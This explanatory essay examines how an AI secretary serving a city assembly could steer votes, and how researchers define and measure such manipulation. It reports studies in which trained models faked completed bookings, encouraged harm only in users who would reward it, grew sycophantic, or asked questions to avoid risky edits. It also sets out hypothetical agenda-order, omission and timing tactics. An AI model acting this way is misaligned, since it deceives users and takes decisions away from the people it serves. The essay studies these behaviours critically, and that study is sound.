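Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the AI's goal on what people would have decided if the AI had not acted. They illustrate this with a goal written in an envelope. If an agent has to pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change that goal. If it has to pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If it has to pursue what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

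The method turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The designers choose a default policy, such as handing out the city's standard briefing and then asking the assembly. In each environment, the AI's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that default. The secretary then has a reason to find out how the assembly would have voted, but no reason to change the real vote to get an easier mandate. It might still try to influence members for other purposes, such as getting them to approve more money.

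The drawback is that the hypothetical vote may be a bad one. Suppose the standard briefing leaves out a survey showing that half the site can't bear a building, and 60 of the 99 members would have voted for a clinic based on that briefing. The secretary shows them the survey, and now only 35 want one. If the secretary follows the hypothetical vote, it has to pursue a clinic that most members no longer want, even though they changed their minds because of an accurate survey that they were glad to see.

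A better default would help, for instance one in which independent experts brief the members. But the assembly never held that vote, so the secretary has to estimate the result, and nobody can check the estimate against a ballot box. The choice of default is also a political decision. On the grid, the default was to visit the mother, which is why her answer counted as correct and the father's did not. A city that made "ask the assembly" the default would have decided that a referendum doesn't count. (Choosing a baseline for measuring an AI's influence raises a similar problem.)

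Democratic procedures also let people change the rules as they go. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, the city would have to define in advance what counts as asking, who counts as the assembly and which answers are final. The rule was meant to protect the members' control over the AI, but fixing these definitions in advance would reduce that control.

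### What if the AI changes what people want?

The clinic example is one case of a general problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an AI should aim for when people's preferences change over time and the AI can affect them.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he values the first one at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If there are at least three rounds, an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets the highest total by converting him. Similarly, members might object beforehand to a campaign for the park but be delighted with the park afterwards.

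Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible aims for the AI and found a serious flaw in each. Five of them bear directly on votes.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| People's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| People's preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if people approve of it afterwards |
| People's preferences at the start | People can't change their minds |
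| The preferences people would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people arrive at better ones |
| Every set of preferences that people might come to have, by doing at least as well as no AI on each | The AI may be unable to do anything |

A city that judged its secretary by how satisfied members were with the finished project would be using the preferences members held at the end. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is similar to the option in the fourth row and has the same drawback.

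Giving the AI a shorter planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It rules out slow campaigns of persuasion, but it can make clickbait more attractive because the AI ignores the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence. If Bob were a reluctant student and the AI a teacher who got him to love mathematics, few people would object. The calculations can show that an AI has a reason to change people's preferences, but not whether the change is legitimate.

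### Do today's models learn their goals this way?

Armstrong and colleagues' agent may seem to have little to do with a real AI secretary, because developers normally train a language model, stop changing it and then release it. When the assembly votes for a clinic, the model reads the result as an instruction. It doesn't collect 10 points for a park or plan how to get a mandate that would earn more points.

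Training can produce similar behaviour even in a model that does no such planning. If people rate a whole interaction, in which they say what they want and then react to what they get, training reinforces whatever led to high ratings. This can include getting people to ask for something easier to provide. The model keeps this habit after training ends.

Some companies also keep training after release. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A secretary with the same flaw might keep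 consulting the assembly about a difficult mandate and never carry it out.

A test on a model that is now far behind the best came closer to the depot example. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. The model learned to pretend that it had made the booking, or to try to change the request, which was hard to satisfy, by talking the user out of the trip. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

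In a therapy task, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it, even when they made up just 2% of users. It recognised them from cues in their background and treated everyone else properly. In an assembly of 99, that would be about two members, and a check on a few random conversations would probably miss them. The researchers also tried using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data, which sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. They had written these simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can produce when some people are exploitable, but doesn't measure how common such people are.

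### Approval from real users and simulated voters

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, so the company released the update. It began to withdraw it three days later.

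Later in 2025, El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*) trained two small models directly on votes from simulated voters. Each model wrote pairs of campaign statements for real candidates, twenty simulated voters with different personalities chose between them, and the model learned from the winners. With the more successful training method, the Llama model's statements beat those of its untrained version about 55% of the time. The share of statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share with populist rhetoric from 23% to 25%, although the model was instructed to stay truthful. These changes are small and came after a short period of training, but they matter because the model was rewarded only for winning.

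Ratings from real people show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs, or in which they handed value judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret.

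A company that trained directly on these ratings would therefore reward some harmful influence. But developers usually train on a preference model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers neither fell nor rose much, although users' ratings had suggested it might rise.

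### How much of this comes from training on approval?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how approval could cause the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. Roughly, it makes a model more sycophantic if, among the answers the model would already give, those that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than those that don't. In the paper's experiments, these reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up tested. The paper also derives a correction, which subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward.

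But most sycophancy may start before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, other AI models already trained on preferences had written many of the example answers, so approval may have shaped those too.

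Findings also depend on how researchers measure sycophancy. Many count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this mixes up how strongly the user's claim pushes the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. The later stages of training change the firmness much more than the push, which may partly explain why studies conflict.

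It also matters who gives the ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found only a weak overall tendency to favour agreement, often in cases where the user was right. But the datasets differed when users made invalid moral claims. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. In a dataset that sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, the rejected answer was the more agreeable one slightly more often, by 2 points.

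Sycophancy differs from steering a vote. A secretary that praised the park to the park bloc and the clinic to the clinic bloc would exploit each member's wish for agreement without pushing the assembly towards the easier plan. It would have an incentive to push for that plan only if its training also rewarded it for how the project turned out. The booking test combined a request with a reward that depended on the outcome, and none of the studies of real users did so as directly.

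A secretary could still become more agreeable without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. A secretary that kept notes on each member to give more helpful answers would work under similar conditions.

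## When does influence become manipulation?

An AI secretary that has learned to talk members out of difficult requests can change a vote. A neutral clerk who has to list one option first can change it too, but few people would call the clerk manipulative. Defining manipulation as steering by illegitimate means is consistent with that reaction but doesn't explain it, because the definition leaves open which means are illegitimate.

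Most philosophers try to answer this question by finding a feature that manipulative acts share, such as deception, and then asking why it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts their answers into a few families, each of which has a counterexample.

### Four accounts and their counterexamples

On one account, influence becomes manipulation when it bypasses people's reasoning, as people once feared subliminal advertising would. But manipulators often rely on their targets' reasoning. For example, a candidate can fill speeches with biblical references so that religious voters think the candidate is one of them. The voters then reasonably infer that the candidate will share their priorities. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, because a graphic picture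 on a cigarette packet would then count as manipulation.

One view is that manipulation is a form of trickery. Robert Goodin's test, from his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, is whether the interference is deceptive and goes against the presumed will of the people subject to it. Noggle proposed a broader version in 1996, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This describes Iago's treatment of Othello well. It doesn't cover teenagers who pressure a friend to smoke by making clear that they will think less of anyone who refuses, because they may be telling the truth.

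On the **pressure** account, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. The manipulator attaches a penalty to refusing, such as a doctor's displeasure, but not one so severe that the target has no real choice. This account covers the teenagers but not Iago, who applies no pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

**Hidden influence.** *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is covert if the people it affects are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A counterexample is a child who manipulates a parent by nagging for a new phone, since the parent knows exactly what is going on.

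AI researchers often define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. It cites a study by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots given hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on which tactics to use. But there is no consensus on the definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes hidden influence as the most influential view in the field, while *Interpersonal Manipulation* says the most influential view is that manipulation is trickery, and argues against it.

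Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover more cases, but it wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle now suggests that both work by inducing a mistake. When people give in to pressure, the mistake is acting against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work, and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is also sceptical about a precise definition, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for a law that targets the worst cases.

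### Winning without changing anyone's mind

In the 1980s the political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by restructuring a choice rather than by changing people's minds, as rhetoric does. People keep the same preferences, but their choices produce a different result. Riker's main examples were controlling the agenda, voting strategically and introducing a new issue that splits the other side.

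One of Riker's cases comes from a letter by Pliny the Younger, a Roman senator. A consul had died, perhaps killed by his household, and the Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute his freedmen. Pliny wanted an acquittal. Suppose that 40 senators in 100 agreed, 35 wanted banishment and 25 wanted execution. If the Senate voted first on whether to punish the freedmen, those who wanted punishment would win by 60 to 40. Pliny insisted on a single three-way division, in which acquittal could win with 40 votes. He failed because the leader of the execution party made a heresthetic move of his own, giving up his proposal and joining the senators who favoured banishment.

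Neither side needed a lie or an appeal to emotion, which is a problem for any account of manipulation that looks for a fault in individual minds. In the bus depot's majority cycle, the option that enters last always wins, so the secretary can make the clinic win by holding it back until the second vote. Every member still votes for the option they prefer each time, and nobody makes a mistake. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) begins with a very broad description of manipulation as getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Even this description doesn't fit, because the members do what they were inclined to do.

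The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation corrupts the way a person chooses between options but leaves the options themselves alone. His definition explicitly excludes agenda setting, which changes the options without corrupting how people choose between them.

Under the hidden-influence account, a voting order that favours the agenda setter can be manipulation if members don't realise that the order decides the result. But the agenda setter doesn't need secrecy to get its way. In the earlier four-policy example, it succeeded even when the voters foresaw every later vote. The pressure account fits that example better, since one bloc voted for its least favourite policy to avoid a result it foresaw. Yet ordinary political bargaining also works by making the outcome worse for those who refuse.

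Michael Klenk's account does better because it focuses on the influencer rather than the target. Klenk argues that manipulators are careless. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals any reason to do what they want. A secretary that puts the clinic last because the last option wins fits this description, whether or not it tells anyone what it is doing. But the account may count too much as manipulation. People also wear suits to job interviews because it works, although a suit reveals little about how well they would do the job.

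On another view, the secretary wronged the group as a whole by using a procedural choice to settle a question that belonged to the assembly, even though it didn't interfere with any member's thinking. This would explain why the complaint is weaker if the members knowingly gave the secretary the right to set the order as it liked.

Choosing an order can be wrong even though some order is unavoidable. The Stanford entry answers a similar argument about framing with the example of a crowded train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

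### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers mostly have human manipulators in mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask how to recognise manipulation by an AI whose designers never intended it. They describe four features a definition could draw on and the difficulties with each, but don't offer a definition themselves.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram. If one arrow runs from the secretary's briefing to the members' vote, and another from the vote to the secretary's reward, the secretary has an incentive to influence the vote. It may never act on that incentive, and a system without one could still copy manipulative behaviour from its training text.

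**Intent** means, roughly, that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Leaving intent out would make a definition too broad, because it would count harmful things that a system did once by accident. Including it means finding some way to detect it. One proposal, by Hal Ashton, has four conditions, which are easy to state for a secretary that picks the date of a vote:

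1. Other dates were available.
2. The secretary can observe the result of the vote.
3. It foresees that this date will lead to a particular result.
4. That result benefits it.

Anyone can check the first two. The others depend on the model's expectations and goals, which a language model doesn't store in a form people can read directly. It may write out its reasoning before it acts, but this text can leave out what determined the choice.

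Carroll and colleagues point to a way around this, based on work by Kenton and colleagues. Testers change the effect of an action and see whether the system adapts. Suppose the assembly is due to visit the local surgery. Testers tell one copy of the secretary that the surgery is overcrowded, so the visit will make members favour a clinic. They tell another copy that it is half empty, so the visit will make members less likely to favour one. If the first copy schedules the vote after the visit and the second before it, the choice of date depends on the likely result. If both schedule it after the visit, the reason may just be that members should see the surgery before they vote.

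Even a clear pattern might come from a habit that training rewarded rather than anything like a plan. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats a systematic pattern as what matters, because it distinguishes manipulation from chance. The philosopher Marcia Baron also sets a lower bar than intent to manipulate, at least for people. In her view, a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. That standard would be easier to apply to a model.

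**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. Someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully accepts it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't accept it is being coerced. Deciding what people need to know is harder. Members may know that an AI wrote the briefing but not how its training affected what it included, and the AI's developers may not know either.

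**Harm** depends on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the secretary's voting order gives the clinic the win. If homes would otherwise have won, the secretary's choice of order benefits the two thirds of members who prefer the clinic to homes. If the park would otherwise have won, the same choice harms the two thirds who prefer the park to the clinic.

Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that software choosing the order of a student's maths exercises would then count as manipulative, because its purpose is to change what the student believes.

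### Five acts by the secretary

Suppose the secretary wants the clinic to win and never states anything false. It could do any of the following:

1. Write a briefing that includes the travel time to the nearest clinic but leaves out the length of the housing waiting list.
2. Hold the clinic back until the second vote.
3. Tell members that it favours the clinic, and give them an accurate and persuasive argument.
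4. Call the vote for the day after members visit an overcrowded surgery.
5. Write a summary that drops a warning from two members that the depot floods.

| Act | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided briefing | No | Yes, if it gives a false impression | Yes | Yes |
| Favourable voting order | No | No | Only if members don't know its effect | Yes |
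| Accurate argument | No | No | No | Only if chosen purely because it works |
| Convenient date | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, unless members know why | Yes |
| Dropped minority view | No | Yes, if members think the summary is complete | Yes, for most members | Yes |

None of the five counts as manipulation under the pressure account. That account would apply if the secretary warned members that anyone who delayed the vote would be blamed for losing the site.

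True statements can trick people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The briefing is a less obvious case because it had to leave something out. Whether it misleads depends on whether the omitted waiting list matters more to the decision than what the secretary included, and the housing and clinic blocs would probably disagree about that.

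Trickery theorists disagree about the dropped warning. Some think manipulation means leading people into what the manipulator considers a mistake, so a secretary that left out the flooding because it judged the point trivial did not manipulate anyone. Others judge by whether the result really is a mistake, which it is if the site floods. The influence is hidden from 97 members but not from the two who gave the warning, so those two could complain.

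The date is the least clear case of the five. The visit gives members relevant information, so a vote the day before could be worse. The visit may also leave them with a stronger feeling than the facts justify, which would fade within a week. On Noggle's 1996 account, the choice of date is manipulative only if the secretary is relying on that excess feeling, and a secretary relying on the information alone could choose the same date.

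Under every account in the table, the accurate argument can count as non-manipulative, although the persuasion experiments suggest that it could change more votes than the other acts. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter standard for democratic persuasion, under which speakers may appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. A secretary would break this rule if it told the housing bloc that a clinic would attract builders and the park bloc that the clinic would come with a garden, when neither point affected its own preference. It is unclear how to apply the rule to a model that can argue either side equally well on request.

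Carroll and colleagues' four features (incentive, intent, harm and covertness) don't settle these disagreements. If a clinic raises the secretary's score, the secretary has the same incentive to perform all five acts and could intend any of them. Whether an act does harm depends on the baseline it is compared with. Only covertness separates the open argument from the other acts, so a definition built on these features would cover much the same acts as the hidden-influence account.

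### What do current rules forbid?

The **EU AI Act** has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques, but only if they meet three conditions. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

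The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the reference to effects weakens that requirement. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can qualify even if it learned manipulative techniques that nobody designed. The requirement of significant harm would probably exclude most of the secretary's acts. The dropped flood warning is the most likely exception, because people could get hurt if the building floods. The Act also regulates, but does not ban, a separate category of high-risk systems, which includes those intended to influence elections or referendums. A secretary that the city intended to be neutral would probably fall outside that category.

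OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that is especially relevant to voting. A model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency because it replaces people's judgement with its own. A secretary that arranged the votes to get a clinic would do this on a small scale.

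The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* already had red lines against using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz reports that they are unchanged. The 2025 version also tells models not to steer users to pursue an agenda of their own, and it counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. That rule would cover the briefing and the summary, but it fits less well if the secretary has no agenda and the city's leaders asked for the slant.

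Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should not create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This check is useful when an act creates no false impression. If a secretary would rather not tell members why it put the clinic last, or why it chose Tuesday, it has probably done something wrong.

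| Act | EU AI Act | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided briefing | Probably allowed | Forbidden if it serves the model's own agenda | Forbidden if meant to mislead |
| Favourable voting order | Allowed | Arguably forbidden | A warning sign if the reason is secret |
| Accurate argument | Allowed | Allowed if members ask for it | Allowed if members ask for it |
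| Convenient date | Probably allowed | Arguably forbidden | A warning sign if the reason is secret |
| Dropped minority view | Possibly forbidden if serious harm is likely | Forbidden if it serves the model's own agenda | Forbidden if meant to mislead |

The companies' rules are stricter than the law, but they are much clearer about what a model tells people than about how it runs a procedure. Applying them to a voting order or a date means stretching general principles. The rules also depend heavily on purpose. If training has led an AI secretary to write a slightly fuller page on the clinic every time, the secretary has no identifiable agenda and doesn't mean to mislead, so the slant could persist without clearly breaking either company's rules.

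Models also don't always follow written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on prompts based on their makers' published rules, with other models judging the answers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better. But a test that grades individual answers would not catch a favourable voting order, because every message the secretary sent to arrange it could be accurate, polite and balanced.

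## How can an AI's influence on a decision be measured?

An auditor checking for a favourable voting order has to look beyond the AI secretary's individual messages and ask whether a different order would have changed the result. This means comparing the real result with a hypothetical one, called the baseline. The auditor has to choose the baseline, and that choice can determine whether the AI looks neutral.

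### Two results, only one of which happens

Suppose many assemblies are choosing between a park and a clinic. For assembly i, let Yᵢ(AI) be the share of members who would vote for the park if the secretary did its usual work, and Yᵢ(base) the share who would do so under the baseline. The secretary's influence on that assembly is:

influenceᵢ = Yᵢ(AI) − Yᵢ(base)

Statisticians call the two shares potential outcomes. Nobody can observe both for the same assembly. But if a coin toss determines which assemblies get the secretary, the difference in average share between assemblies with and without the secretary estimates its average influence.

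An average can hide a lot. If the secretary always favours the cheaper plan, and the park is cheaper in half the cities, its influence on the park's share may average out at zero. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, avoid this problem with a measure of how far an online platform can change its users' behaviour:

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the platform, of (1/n) Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

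Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what the user would do if the platform took action f. E is an average over chance, and the sum covers all n users. Distances are never negative, so opposite changes don't cancel. The formula measures how much the platform could change users' behavior, whether or not it ever does. An experiment with any single action gives a lower bound on P.

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the same problem. It runs a model repeatedly with and without showing it another model's answer, and counts shifts towards that answer separately from shifts away from it.

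### Four baselines

Suppose that, with the secretary, the park gets 54 of 99 votes on average. These invented figures show how its influence could depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Votes for the park | Secretary's influence | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, so members read the documents themselves | 49 | +5 | Does using AI change the result? |
| A human clerk | 54 | 0 | Does replacing the clerk change it? |
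| A different model | 54 | 0 | Does the choice of model change it? |
| The same model, but with lots deciding the order, the date and which facts to include | 50 | +4 | Do the secretary's own choices change it? |

A city that compared the secretary with its old clerk would conclude that the secretary was neutral, but the clerk may also have favoured the park. Drawing lots shows the effect of the secretary's choices, but it would miss any slant in the model's writing, which both versions would share.

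*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found a similar contrast in an experiment with 4,088 Americans. Participants talked to one of six models about policy or, in the control group, about travel. The policy conversations changed people's views compared with the control group, but the six models' effects did not differ significantly overall, so an auditor who only compared the models with each other would have missed almost all of their influence.

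Hewitt and colleagues also used a more demanding baseline, the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue with the help of balanced briefings and competing experts. Across 65 proposals, conversations with AI tended to move average opinion in the same direction as earlier polls had. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the conversations did not. The models therefore look better in an audit of average opinion than in an audit of partisan division. The polls are not a perfectly neutral standard, because someone had to choose what went into the briefings.

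The right baseline, such as a human facilitator, may also be too expensive. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues compared AI facilitators only with no facilitator, partly because few organisations would pay a professional to run a five-minute meeting. Their results can't show whether a human facilitator would have shifted the money in the same way.

### Opinions, votes and winners

Studies of influence may report a change in average opinion, in vote share or in who wins, and these measures can differ greatly. Suppose members rate the park from 0 to 100 and vote for it if their rating is above 50. If all 99 ratings rise by five points but none crosses 50, the average rises by five points and no vote changes. If two members' ratings rise from 49 to 51 and the rest stay the same, the average rises by only 0.04 points, but two votes change.

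A two-point shift in vote share changes the margin by four points. It turns a 51 to 49 result into 49 to 51, but doesn't change who wins a 60 to 40 vote.

The chance of changing the winner depends on how close the vote would have been. Suppose 49% of residents favour the park and 99 randomly chosen members vote independently. The park wins about 42% of the time. If the secretary adds two points to the park's support, the park wins 58% of the time. If support starts at 60%, the same two points raise the park's chance only from 98% to 99%.

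### How many assemblies would a test need?

To compare vote shares p₁ and p₂ in two groups of people who vote independently, an experiment needs about this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the experiment's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at 80%. To detect a shift from 50% to 52%, each group needs about 9,800 people.

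Members of an assembly don't vote independently, because they hear the same arguments and talk to each other. If each assembly has 99 members and the correlation between two members' votes is 0.05, the experiment needs 1 + (99 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.9 times as many people as it would if they voted independently. That is about 58,000 people, or 580 assemblies, in each group.

| Shift from 50% | People per group if they vote independently | Assemblies of 99 per group if votes correlate at 0.05 |
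|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 580 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 93 |
| 10 points | 385 | 23 |

A single city could never run the largest of these tests, but a supplier whose model served hundreds of cities might be able to run one of the smaller ones.

We can learn much less from a single real vote. With a correlation of 0.05, the park's share would have a standard deviation of about 12 points across assemblies, even if the secretary behaved identically in all of them. If the park gets 55% in an assembly with the secretary and 50% in one without it, the difference could easily be chance.

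Even for a single decision, the margin of the vote shows how much influence it would have taken to change the winner. After a vote of 66 to 33, the AI secretary would have had to change 17 members' votes. If the records also show that it left out a warning about flooding, that would prove that it behaved badly, but not that it changed the result.

A model might also be replaced before a large trial of it ends. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) shows how to estimate bounds on a new model's effect using a trial of an older one. It assumes that people do at least as well after a correct prediction about them as after an incorrect one. This may be reasonable for a medical diagnosis, but the assembly's choice between a park and a clinic has no correct answer to check a prediction against.

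### Rerunning the AI's part

An auditor can run a model twice on the same material, but can't have an assembly meet twice without its members remembering the first meeting. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) explains that a model running without randomness always gives the same output for the same input. A researcher can therefore change one detail and directly observe the output with and without the change. Most deployed models have some randomness, so auditors have to repeat each run. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, suggest 15 to 25 repetitions of each question.

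Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used reruns to test whether a chatbot's memory of a user affects which sources it cites about elections. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterms, either with no memory or with one of nine short memories, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar repeated each combination ten times, which produced 3,000 answers without any human participants. For each question, the models had the same ten search results. Hagar shuffled the results but kept their order the same within each pair of answers, one with a memory and one without.

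A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. Given a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%. OpenAI's three models never cited these articles, so the average increase of 6.3 points across all six models is not typical of any of them.

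Hagar also included an irrelevant memory, that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. A memory that the user was a Democrat had no statistically significant effect on citations compared with no memory, but it moved them slightly to the left compared with the houseplant memory. When an effect is this small, whether an audit reports it can depend on which of two reasonable baselines the audit uses.

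Reruns can't show how people react, such as whether a cited article persuades readers, bores them or makes them suspicious. Reruns also hold the conversation fixed, whereas real members would respond to the secretary's first summary, which would change what it had to summarise next.

An auditor can partly fill this gap by combining reruns with a smaller human experiment. Suppose one copy of the secretary is told that the city's leaders favour the park and puts the park first in 70% of its briefings, while another is told that they favour the clinic and puts the park first in 30%. If an experiment with readers finds that putting the park first gains it five votes, then changing the leaders' stated preference from the clinic to the park gains the park (0.7 − 0.3) × 5 = 2 votes on average. This method is much cheaper than finding a two-vote difference among hundreds of assemblies, but it assumes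 that group discussion doesn't strengthen or cancel the briefing's effect.

### Whose words reach the final text?

Auditors can also check what happens to each person's contribution. A toy example in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows why this has to be done speaker by speaker. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. On a common measure of text similarity, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, and an accurate paraphrase only 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues instead had a model reconstruct what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and compared this with the original speech. On this test the paraphrase scored 0.56 and the swapped version 0.50.

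The method was applied to five models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates. Four of the models clearly represented some speakers better than others depending on when they spoke. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small open models favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention did not help. Speakers of languages other than English also tended to fare worse, and left-of-centre parties fared better.

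The speeches stayed in their real order, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between people who speak early in a parliament and those who speak late. An auditor could check this by shuffling the speeches and summarising them again. The pattern also differed between models, so a city would need to test the model its own secretary uses.

An AI's measured influence can depend on whether we trace words or ideas. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in groups of 24, where random pairs described an abstract shape to each other over 40 rounds. When a third of the members were AI agents, the agents' contribution to the group's final vocabulary scored 60.7%. The score adjusts for the number of agents, so equal contributions per member would give 50%, not 33%. The equivalent score for the underlying concepts works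 out at about 36%, which means the agents supplied more than their share of the words but less than their share of the ideas.

Neither kind of tracing measures influence on a vote. If everyone has already heard a member's warning, repeating it in the summary adds nothing. A remark may also change several minds without appearing in the final text.

### Keeping a record of what the AI does

Once an election is over, auditors can't go back and test what a chatbot was telling voters during the campaign. Metaxa and Engler therefore propose continuous monitoring, in which researchers put the same questions to AI systems every day or week and save the answers. Their own system, AI Watchman, covers hundreds of topics. In September 2025, as Texas debated a bill restricting abortion pills, it recorded that GPT-5 was refusing questions related to abortion more often. The refusal rate returned to normal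 a week later. The timing does not prove that the debate caused the change, but without the saved answers, researchers could not have investigated a possible link.

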